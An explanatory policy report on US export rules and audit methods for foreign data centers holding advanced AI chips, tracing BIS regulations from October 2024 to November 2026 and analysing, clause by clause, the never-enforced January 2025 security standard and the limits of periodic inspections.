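# Security standards and audits for foreign data centers that receive US AI chips

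## Trusted data-center operators and what an audit has to show

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and attaches security conditions to some of the sales it allows. A foreign company that wants thousands of these chips for a data center may have to guard the building in a prescribed way, vet its staff, screen its customers, account for its hardware and admit inspectors. These conditions are meant to keep the chips and their computing power away from buyers whom US law bars, especially companies based in China.

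### Export controls and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military uses. One arm of the agency processes licence applications and drafts rules, and another looks for violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Controls*, a government guide for exporters.

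A licence is the agency's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Most dual-use goods don't need one. According to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Licenses Under the Export Administration Regulations*, the need for a licence usually depends on the item's technical classification, the destination country, the parties involved and the intended use. A licence can carry conditions that last after delivery. The EAR also cover later transfers, so reselling a chip from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one country, can require separate permission even if the chip is already in use.

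BIS put advanced AI chips under strict controls in October 2022 and extended the controls to more countries a year later. It explained in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that adversaries want the chips to build AI for military uses such as faster battlefield decisions, electronic warfare and mass surveillance, and that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear arms. The countries of most concern are in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of states under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to ship these chips to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the firm operates elsewhere. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this rule.

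Those military worries concern what somebody computes, and a chip's location is an imperfect proxy for that because a barred company can rent time on the same chips in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think-tank study, calls this kind of cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. BIS responded in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a licence to send chips to a data center that supplies a large volume of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also covers data centers that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. The legality of earlier rentals of this kind is disputed, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),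 describes BIS's statements on the point as contestable.

### Why some operators count as trusted

BIS does not refuse every sale to countries that worry it, though it could. It reasons that in some countries where exports need a licence, a well-run data center could still use the chips for good purposes, such as medicine or education, at an acceptable risk. It is hard to tell which data centers meet that description.

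A trusted operator is one that the US government has examined in advance and that has accepted conditions. The clearest example is Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) status, which BIS created in 2024. An approved operator can receive chips under one general authorization instead of many separate licences, according to *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review each application. They consider the applicant's current and likely customers, its dealings with sanctioned organizations, its plans for physical and network security, its suppliers, and its record under US export law. They also want assurances from the host country's government. The operator must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, which BIS wants partly to guard against "both the misuse and diversion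 of computing resources".

Nearly all of that vetting takes place before the first chip arrives. Officials learn little from an application's documents and promises about what the operator will do two years later, when a customer offers a good price for spare capacity. They can find that out only through checks after delivery.

### Diversion and unauthorized use

After delivery, controlled chips can still be diverted, meaning moved to a place or an owner that the export authorization does not allow. The best-known form is smuggling into China. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that more than 100,000 AI chips were smuggled there in 2024. Diversion can also happen without crossing a border, for example when an operator with Data Center VEU status moves its servers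 to a building across town that its authorization does not list.

In unauthorized use, the chips stay where BIS approved them and only data moves, but the customer or purpose is one that the authorization does not allow.

Officials do not always distinguish unauthorized use from diversion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) lists them separately among the grounds for an unfavorable finding about a buyer, while the International Trade Administration combines them by referring to diversion to unauthorized uses and users. The difference matters to auditors because the evidence for each is in a different place.

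An operator might have 10,000 approved chips, each rated at 15,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. Regulators add up TPP across chips to size a cluster. An auditor counts the chips, matches every serial number against the shipping records and finds all 10,000. If the operator had sold 200 of them to a dealer in another country, the auditor would have found 200 missing.

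Now suppose the operator has sold no chips but has leased 2,000 of them over the internet, without a licence, to a local firm whose parent company is in Shanghai. The lease comes to 30,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule sets a threshold for such customers of 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or across several linked ones, so the lease is two and a half times the limit. The auditor would still count 10,000 chips, even if the operator had leased out all of them.

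To find the lease, the auditor would have to read contracts, bills and access logs, and then work out who owns the local firm. Even ownership may not settle whether the use is legal, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same customer using the same chips may therefore be within the law or outside it depending on what it runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), another IAPS report, treats the location of the chips, the identity of the end user and the end use as separate things to verify, each with its own methods, and a chip count helps verify only the location.

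### Four kinds of check

In an audit, an examiner checks an operator against written conditions and reports a finding to someone who relies on it. An inspection is narrower and consists of a person visiting the site to look. Some audits include inspections, and others consist entirely of paperwork. In discussions of AI chips, "audit" can refer to at least four activities, and much confusion comes from assuming that an operator who has passed one has passed the rest.

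A security assessment checks a facility and its computer systems against a list of controls, such as door locks, staff vetting, encryption and sign-in logs. The usual model is FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, whose strictest baseline is FedRAMP High. Private firms that FedRAMP recognizes, called Third-Party Assessment Organizations (3PAOs), assess each cloud provider every year. The provider hires and pays the firm, and government agencies rely on its report. Most of the controls exist to keep intruders out, so a facility could do well on every control while the operator knowingly or unknowingly rents to a barred customer under a signed contract.

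A physical inventory is a count of the chips, or of the servers that hold them. The operator often does the counting itself. Data Center VEUs, for example, send BIS an inventory record twice a year, with the dates on which chips arrived and the names of those who received them. In export control, counting by independent firms is mostly a proposal. Grunewald wants BIS to accredit private auditors, whom importers of certain goods would have to hire. On a standard visit, the auditor would check that the number of servers matches expectations and then inspect a few more closely, chosen at random. The closer inspection is useful because a server's case can stay in its rack after someone has removed the chips. The proposal calls for about 70 visits a month for every million chips, with more visits to larger sites, at a cost of roughly $2.5 million a year. That is about $3,000 a visit, which looks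 low for work that could involve a long flight, but Grunewald considers the total an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Avellar notes that no accreditation system for such auditors existed in 2026.

Customer and usage records need a reviewer who works more like a bank's compliance officer than a stock-taker. The operator compiles these records, and a Data Center VEU must report to BIS twice a year on how it is using its computing power and who its current customers are. US officials may also inspect the underlying files on site. Before any sale, exporters search company filings for hidden owners and compare a buyer's stated purpose with its ordinary line of business, but Avellar cautions that ownership screening works only as a filter before export and cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers must also look into their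 own customers' direct and indirect owners. The obvious weakness is that the operator, which compiles the records, has the most to lose from accurate ones.

US officials also make visits that BIS calls end-use checks. A visit is a pre-license check if it takes place before BIS grants a license, and a post-shipment verification if it takes place after delivery. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a specialist first picks out a risky shipment or buyer from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange a date with the help of the US embassy, so the company may well know about the visit in advance. An export control officer or another US official makes the visit and collects evidence. A BIS supervisor then rates the check favorable, unfavorable or unverified.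 An unverified rating covers visits that the officer could not complete, for instance because the company refused access or the officer could not find the goods. If BIS cannot verify a company, it may examine later applications more closely or add the company to one of its public lists of suspect parties.

These visits have no fixed interval. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 a year across all the goods it controls and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Probably very few of the visits are routine checks on AI chips. BIS chooses sites by risk, so a data center that looks harmless on paper could go years without a visit. Data Center VEUs have agreed to on-site reviews by US officials, but under the 2024 rule these take place "as necessary", with no minimum.

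### A check at one moment and continuous monitoring

Each check described so far shows only the situation on the day it was done. If an inventory accounts for every chip on 1 January, but ten servers leave on 2 January and the next count is on 1 July, the loss can go unnoticed for six months. By then the servers may have changed hands several times.

Continuous monitoring means collecting data automatically, without a visit, and often enough that the gaps last hours or days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to locate chips. Physical inspections could begin at once but require access to the building, whereas mechanisms on the chip could report its location remotely. Avellar describes one way to do this, in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply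 within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 750 kilometers away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, possibly including periodic location checks of this general type, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Location reporting by chips differs from ordinary checks only in degree, since a chip that reports once a day is unobserved for the rest of the day. It offers little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on. Like a chip count, it also doesn't show who the customers are, even if frequent reports confirm that all 10,000 chips are in the right building. Monitoring use continuously would require different data, about accounts, payments and workloads, which operators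 and their customers have reasons to keep private.

More frequent counts would also reveal diverted chips sooner, but they would not help detect a prohibited lease. A chip that has been sold is still missing at the next count, unless the operator replaces it with one borrowed from another site. A lease can begin and end between counts without changing the hardware, so any trace of it would be in files that the operator keeps.

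### The question and the evidence

The value of security conditions on foreign data centers depends on whether periodic audits can detect chips that leave a site, or that barred customers use, between visits. Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, though none was gathered to answer it. Legal texts and licence terms establish which checks an operator must accept, but not whether anyone carried them out. Inspection mathematics gives a detection probability, the chance that a program of visits finds a given violation within a stated time, assuming that the auditor picks at random and reports honestly. Experiments on auditors test that assumption when the audited firm pays the auditor. BIS's record of end-use checks is the closest thing to direct experience, but it covers dual-use goods of every sort, most of them very different from a rack of AI servers. The known cases of diversion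 involve the relevant hardware, but they include only diversions that were caught.

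## The rules from October 2024 to December 2026

In just over two years, BIS wrote security rules for foreign data centers, rewrote them, announced that it would not enforce the new version, and then repealed it. Supplement No. 10, the long list of security conditions that the next section covers clause by clause, is part of the version that BIS never enforced.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned firm runs a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and wants 10,000 of the most powerful American chips.

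### October 2024: approval in advance

The Data Center VEU rule took effect on 2 October 2024, the day it appeared in the Federal Register (2024). BIS added it to an existing program for trusted buyers in China and India, which it renamed General VEU. Joining was voluntary. Applicants that BIS rejected could still seek ordinary licences, and rejection created no new licence requirement.

The Johor firm did not need any of this in 2024, because it could buy the chips without a licence. The new status was open only in countries where the chips already needed a licence, excluding those under a US arms embargo, so it was not available in Malaysia.

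For an operator in a country that did have one, such as the United Arab Emirates, the application was a request for an advisory opinion, which either the operator or a supplier could file. The applicant had to describe how it would guard every site that would hold controlled chips, and its policies for deciding which employees could enter the building or log in to its machines. It also had to supply an information security plan that covered the relevant standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), logging, staff vetting and incident handling. A cloud provider also had to include the standard configuration it gave its tenants and explain how it managed their identities.

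In that plan, the applicant had to state how much computing power its various end uses would require, which could help officials detect unauthorized use. If an operator wrote in its application that a hospital group needed 200 chips, and reported two years later that the same group was using 3,000, an official with both documents could question the increase. However, an operator who meant to cheat would make sure the two documents were consistent.

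The End-User Review Committee, which includes the four reviewing departments, reviewed the application. Some of the factors it considered were outside the applicant's control. The operator's government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give the required assurances, and the committee also considered the quality of that country's export controls. Even a well-run company would have had difficulty if its government did not want to negotiate with Washington.

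If the committee approved, BIS sent a letter that named the permitted items and set the conditions. According to the Federal Register, BIS would tailor these conditions to the risks. The rule gives only examples, such as physical and network security, no access for people who work for organizations of concern, inspections by US officials, and a limit on the computing power that the operator supplies to such organizations or their countries. Two approved operators could therefore have had quite different duties, and outsiders would have struggled to find out because the public list of validated end users has columns for each company's items and addresses but not for its conditions.

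The duties after approval were mostly paperwork. Everything in the application counted as a continuing statement of fact, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, and BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status. Before the first shipment, the exporter had to get an end-use certificate from the operator and then tell the operator in writing what it was sending. Companies that shipped chips on from a third country had to report quantities and values to BIS twice a year, and the operator had to report its inventory on the same schedule. BIS could compare the two sets of figures to find shipments that never arrived. The comparison would be much less useful for finding servers secretly removed after they entered the inventory, because only the operator reported what happened after delivery.

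The report on January to June was due on 15 July, so a barred customer who signed up on 2 January would first appear in a report 194 days later, if the operator listed it. If that customer left in May, it might not appear at all, because the rule requires "a list of current customers" and does not specify whether this includes customers who have left. BIS also promised to review records "on a periodic basis" but did not specify how often.

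BIS expected ten applications under the rule. The rule also says that if an item stops needing a licence for the place where the data center stands, the VEU conditions attached to that item end as well. A later rule that lifts the licence requirement would therefore also end the security duties, even if there were good reasons for them.

### January 2025: a worldwide rule that BIS did not enforce

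The October text stood unchanged for about three months. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some closed AI models. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter hostile to the rule, describes three groups of countries: a small circle of allies with free access, embargoed countries with none, and more than 120 countries in between with national caps on computing power.

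The rule also split Data Center VEU status in two. A universal VEU had to have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and could build in many countries under one approval. A national VEU could come from almost any country outside the embargoed group, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it built, and a ceiling limited how much computing power it could install there. Both kinds of applicant faced the same conditions, which BIS published in January in Supplement No. 10. In October, BIS had published its questions for applicants but left the conditions to a private letter.

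On paper, the Johor firm would now need either national VEU status or a licence that fitted under Malaysia's cap. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A legal summary on JD Supra gives a later compliance date, 15 January 2026, for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10, which contain the baseline security obligations.

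On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The deadline for the baseline security paragraphs was still eight months away.

The announcement was a press release, which does not repeal a regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to make risk-based decisions about how far to comply. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to decide whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. That question concerned Congress's rights more than the operators' duties. In practice Commerce decides whether to enforce the EAR, and it had said it would not enforce this part.

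The text therefore stayed in the federal regulations. CustomsMobile's copy, *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, checked on 26 August 2026, still includes Supplement No. 10, with its requirements for national and universal VEUs. A compliance officer who looked up the regulations that summer would have found a detailed security standard in force, and would have known to ignore it only if they also knew about the press release. The Johor firm could keep buying without a licence.

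### January to May 2026: China, a withdrawn draft and a clarification

The delayed security paragraphs came due on 15 January 2026, but nobody was enforcing them. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on chip sales to China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is older than the company's best chips but still needs a licence. BIS had previously reviewed applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case and attaches strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The change came alongside higher US tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds.

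The conditions are more concrete than those in the October 2024 rule. A laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. Pillsbury reports that the laboratory must have relevant qualifications, meet conflict-of-interest requirements and not be controlled by a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume it ships to customers for use in the United States.

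The rule also requires attention to the physical security of the chips at the buyer's site and to the recipient's procedures for screening customers and preventing unauthorized remote use. An outside laboratory subject to independence rules checks that the chip is what the seller says it is before it leaves the United States, but this check can't show where the chip is a year later. After delivery, when the chip could be diverted, the rule relies on the recipient's own arrangements, as described to BIS.

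BIS meanwhile worked on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described the project as a partial rescission of the Diffusion Rule plus "a more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI abroad. A draft from the same weeks would have provided for site visits at very large clusters. It was probably part of the same project, but the only evidence is the timing, because the office does not publish the text of rules under review. The draft never took effect, but it suggests that officials in early 2026 still wanted to reserve inspections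 for the biggest sites. That would have been a reasonable use of scarce inspectors, but a 10,000-chip site like the one in Johor would have been checked only through paperwork.

With the draft gone, exporters asked BIS whether a November 2023 requirement on sales to firms controlled from embargoed countries still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into the same section as its new worldwide requirement, which BIS had since promised not to enforce.

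In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it had not, because the promise covered only destinations and not sales to firms with an embargoed parent. If a group in Shenzhen owned the Johor firm, the sale would have needed a licence throughout. BIS added that "bona fide operators" of data centers that already held chips could keep using, storing and servicing the chips "until further notice" if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. The guidance does not define a bona fide operator or set any security standard, reporting duty or inspection requirement.

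That confusion illustrates a drawback of leaving a rule on the books without enforcing it. For a year, firms had reason to wonder whether one of the main prohibitions on supplying Chinese companies abroad was still in force, only because of the section number under which BIS had filed it.

### November 2026: five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The latest text is the interim final rule of 19 November 2026. "Interim final" means that it already has legal force while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order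 changed the official term, but the chips are the same.

Its best-known part controls the rental of computing power to Chinese and other embargoed customers. BIS had previously treated such rentals as a service outside its jurisdiction, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The second part matters just as much for the Johor firm, which could buy freely on 18 November but needed a licence on the 19th. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, on the ground that these countries carry a higher risk of diversion than most. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the country-based requirements that existed before the Diffusion Rule, which cover the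 Gulf states.

The new requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips destined for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever passes the chips on must file them. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026.

BIS presumably trusts an American parent company because US courts and regulators can reach it. A fine is easier to collect from a company with billions in American assets than from a dealer in a free-trade zone. But ownership is a weak guide to what happens inside a data center. An American company's site in Johor hires from the same labor market as its neighbor and may use the same contractors. The reports don't solve this problem because they come from the seller, which knows what it shipped and where but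 would have to ask the operator what is still in the racks a month later.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Unlike the October 2024 rule, which asked host governments for promises in advance, the new rule requires no negotiation with them.

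### Which standard binds an operator now

The November rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule's regulations, according to Morrison Foerster, which names two parts that remain: a licence exception connected with chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of a provision that puts some foreign-made chips under US control. Neither concerns data center security.

| Text | When it applied to operators | Force in December 2026 |
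|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU rule, October 2024 | From 2 October 2024, for operators that BIS approved | Probably repealed |
| Supplement No. 10, January 2025 | Never enforced | Almost certainly repealed |
| Policy on H200-class chips for China, January 2026 | From 15 January 2026, through licences | Apparently unchanged |
| Draft replacement rule, early 2026 | Never | Withdrawn |
| Guidance of 31 May 2026 | Restated a requirement from November 2023 | Requirement continues |
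| Interim final rule, November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 | In force, open to comment |

The first two rows need some explanation. Supplement No. 10 is the easier case, and the November rule very probably removed it. The Diffusion Rule created the supplement as part of its version of the VEU program, and BIS says the repeal is meant to remove the changes that the Diffusion Rule made. The November rule also lists part 748 of the EAR, which contained the supplement, among the parts it amends. The supplement was written for national and universal VEUs, and it would be very odd if it had remained after both categories were gone.

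The whole Data Center VEU program has probably gone, but this is less certain because the program is older than the Diffusion Rule. A simple repeal of that rule would return section 748.15, which contains the VEU program, to its October 2024 wording, and Data Center VEU status would survive in its first form. Gayed reports that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from the section altogether. But he also writes that the rule erased the program's "cap structure", which would fit a return to the October 2024 wording, and an investment newsletter is weak evidence on a point of regulatory law. An operator that was counting on VEU status should check the current wording of section 748.15 before spending money on an application.

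Whether or not the October 2024 program is still in force, no published security standard, including FedRAMP High, now binds foreign data centers in general. The program never contained a fixed standard, only a list of topics for the application and conditions that BIS would write for each operator.

An operator must follow the terms of its own licence, and licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia include their own security terms. The November rule's checks on customers' owners are relevant to unauthorized use but do not cover doors, guards or serial numbers. The closest thing to a general written requirement on physical security is the January 2026 policy, which governs H200-class chips for buyers in China and Macau. Oddly, a published rule requires an applicant who wants to sell such chips to Shanghai to address the buyer's physical security, while an applicant who wants to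 sell better chips to an American-owned site in Johor only has to file a report.

### Published standards or conditions set licence by licence

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS argued in 2024 that having data center operators meet strict requirements once, in advance, would ensure high standards of physical and cyber security while reducing the burden on industry.

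Publishing the requirements, as BIS did in January 2025, has benefits that the agency's argument leaves out. An operator can design a building to meet a known standard, which is cheaper than altering it later. Auditors can all work from the same text, so findings about sites in Brazil and Thailand are roughly comparable. Outsiders can also criticize the standard. If it allows two years between visits, for example, a researcher can point that out, and a member of Congress may take up the issue.

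The collapse of the Diffusion Rule is weak evidence against published security standards, which were dropped with it mainly because BIS had put them in the same document. Gayed calls the rule central planning and argues that it drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. But his complaint, like much of the political fight, is about caps, country groups and model weights. A government can require locked server halls and accurate inventories without rationing chips.

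The better argument for individual conditions is that sites differ. A university that wants 500 chips for weather research presents less risk than a new company with opaque owners that wants 50,000, and a single list of conditions will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. BIS relied on this reasoning when it chose tailored letters in 2024. Individual licences also give officials repeated leverage, because an operator that wants more chips next year has to apply again, and BIS can hold the next shipment until the last one is accounted for. A general authorization gives up most of that leverage, although BIS could always revoke it.

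One drawback of setting terms licence by licence is that outsiders usually can't learn whether a licence calls for inspections or whether anyone carried them out, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, restricts the release of information from licence applications. Conditions may also depend more on a buyer's bargaining power than on risk, since a large buyer with its government's support can negotiate in a way that the Johor firm cannot. Someone also has to write each set of terms and follow up on it, and that work has grown now that five more countries need licences.

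The choice depends largely on how much one trusts BIS to do that work without outside scrutiny. For audits in particular, a published minimum seems safer, because auditors need a text to audit against and the public needs to know what a clean report covers. BIS could combine the two by publishing a minimum that includes a maximum interval between visits and adding private conditions for riskier sites. The summary of the November rule proposes no such minimum, but anyone who wants one can ask for it during the comment period, which runs until 19 January.

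## The January 2025 standard, clause by clause

*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* is the closest BIS has come to publishing such a minimum. No operator ever had to follow it, but it is the most detailed public account of what US officials wanted from a trusted data center. Of its 19 clauses, the first 12 mostly concern policy, such as what an operator may do with its chips and what it must report, and the rest mostly concern security. The text gives no reasons, so readers have to infer the threat behind each clause from its wording.

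The Johor firm would have applied as a national VEU, which would first have required an arrangement between Malaysia's government and Washington. Under clause 12, if either government ended that arrangement, BIS could withdraw the firm's status even if the firm had done nothing wrong. The entry test in clause 1 is less strict. An applicant needs a record of meeting security standards, obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so, which means a company that had never run a large data center could qualify in principle.

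### The building and its guards

Clause 14 contains the physical rules. It forbids windows in server core areas, presumably because thieves could enter through them and cameras outside could see in. An auditor can check this in about an hour by walking through the building with a floor plan. The result is unlikely to change before the next visit, because adding a window would require construction work.

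Guarding is much easier to neglect. The operator needs either a roving patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time. An AI server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, so 15 minutes is probably short enough to limit a burglary to a few machines. An auditor could read the patrol logs and alarm records or, better, trip a sensor without warning and time the response. But a good result shows only that the guards were alert during the test, and the operator employs them. Guards also do little to stop a sale that management has arranged, because a truck ordered by the operator will have the papers it needs to pass the gate.

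The same clause adds nine controls from NIST's catalogue to those in FedRAMP High. One of them, PE-3(3), requires guards at the entrances around the clock, so an operator that chose to protect its fence with sensors would still have needed people at the doors. Another, CA-8(3), requires testers to try to get past the building's physical barriers.

Clause 14 also cites three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a Defense Department manual on building rooms for highly classified intelligence. BIS did not require data centers to meet the rest of the manual. An auditor would want construction drawings and photographs as well as a site visit, since finished walls hide some building details.

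Operators must also have procedures to address and prevent the seizure of chips. BIS did not specify who might seize them. It could be armed robbers, a lender whose loan has gone bad, or a host government in a dispute with Washington. An auditor could check whether the loan agreements use the chips as collateral and ask whom the site manager would call in an emergency. Written procedures won't stop a government from taking the chips by force. A way to disable the chips remotely might make seizure pointless, but the clause does not require one.

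The tampering requirement is the most relevant to diversion. The operator must have software and hardware that detect and defeat illicit modification. This could mean numbered seals, sensors that record when someone opens a server's case, and checks on the chips' built-in software at start-up. If someone removes eight chips from a server and leaves the case in the rack, a sensor could record the time. The record is useful to an auditor only if the operator can't edit it, but clause 14 doesn't cover where the records go.

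Finally, the operator must review its security plans, considering who might attack, where the site is weak, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. An auditor could ask to see the review and any changes the operator made because of it.

### Networks and model weights

Clause 14 places secret training techniques and the weights of advanced AI models in the highest federal category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Clause 15 covers network security against intruders who break in over the internet. It requires the operator to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and to take the actions that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends under each goal the sheet cites.

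The NSA wrote the sheet as advice, which makes it awkward to use as an audit standard. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a site had followed a given practice or only tried to. To get consistent findings, someone would have had to turn the sheet into a checklist with a pass mark for each item.

Clause 15 also requires logs and other records of usage, including the use of outside companies' interfaces and of tools for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). These logs are the standard's best evidence for finding unauthorized use, but BIS did not specify what they must contain. If a log includes the customer's account, the number of chips and the hours, an auditor can compare it with the bills. A log that shows only that the machines were busy would technically be a record of usage but nearly useless.

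The most technical requirements cover the model weights that the January 2025 rule controlled. These were the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The operator must store them on devices that no other organization uses. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, it must determine how much data the interface needs to send to function, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If an attacker could extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the interface may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one for querying the model.

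The test is a division. The time to extract the weights is their size divided by the output rate:

T = S / r

For a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each, S is 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 182 days, or 15.7 million seconds, so an interface fails the test if its cap is above roughly 64,000 bytes a second.

A monitoring dashboard that sends 10,000 bytes a second would need 100 million seconds, a little over three years, to send the whole model, so it passes. An engineer's file connection at one gigabit a second carries 125 million bytes a second and could send the model in 8,000 seconds, just over two hours. The operator would have to slow that connection drastically or replace it with a low-bandwidth channel.

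A public chat service with 1,000 simultaneous users, each receiving 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at about four bytes per token, sends about 200,000 bytes a second. Users see only answers, but an attacker who had taken over the server might hide pieces of the weights in the outgoing traffic, which is presumably why the clause covers indirect access. Stealing the weights at that rate would take 58 days, so the service fails the test. Failing is a small burden for the operator, because a chat service already sends data slowly, although the operator would still have to secure it against such attacks. The cap therefore matters most for internal connections, such as backup links and administrators' tools.

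BIS did not specify whether the cap applies to each user or to the whole service, or how to account for compression. If an auditor applies the cap to each user, each user receives 200 bytes a second, and theft at that rate takes 158 years. If a thief can shrink the weights to half a byte per parameter, the allowed rate falls by half.

An auditor could ask for the list of interfaces, the calculation for each and the traffic logs, and then try to copy a dummy file faster than the cap allows. All of this protects the model but provides almost no evidence about where the chips are.

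### What the operator may do with the chips

Clause 4 bars an operator from transferring chips, without BIS's permission, to anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, to people who work for parties on US sanctions lists, or to people at high risk of helping to divert chips. Clause 9 makes the operator responsible for preventing its hardware from being used in work for D:5 military and intelligence bodies, in censorship, or in arbitrary surveillance, but it does not explain how an operator that rents out computing power would know about such uses.

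Under clause 7, an operator needs BIS's permission to train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold in a country outside a list of close allies, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. It may fine-tune a model of that size without permission if the fine-tuning takes no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training, which is 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model at the threshold.

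A twice-yearly chip report could miss a violation. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, so a chip rated at 15,000 TPP can do at most 1,875 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the Johor firm's 10,000 chips ran at 40 percent of that peak, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 154 days. Chip reports are due on 1 February and 1 August, 181 days apart, so the firm could start and finish training a forbidden model between them. The August report would still be accurate, because every chip would be in its rack.

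Clause 7 also leaves room for Chinese customers. It expressly permits renting out computing power for inference, the everyday running of a finished model, unless the US restricts domestic data centers in the same way. On a plain reading, the Johor firm could have rented 2,000 chips to a company with a Shanghai parent for inference, or to train a model below the threshold, as long as the company was not backed by a military or sanctioned body. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis of the January 2025 rule for companies, says the VEU route closes the loophole through which Chinese companies rented foreign data centers. The rule's text supports that only for the largest training runs. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is much stricter on this point.

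Clauses 5 and 6 apply only to universal VEUs. An allied company may place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the list of close allies and no more than 7 percent in any one country off the list, such as Malaysia. A US company must keep at least half its computing power at home. BIS could not check these shares by inspecting one site, so it would have had to add up the company's own reports. Clause 8 restricts where an operator may keep the weights of controlled models and requires compliance with clauses 14, 15 and 18 to store them outside the allied countries.

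### Staff

Clause 18 addresses the threat of recruited insiders. A technician with a badge can swap serial-number labels, and a system administrator can open an account for a customer who should not have one.

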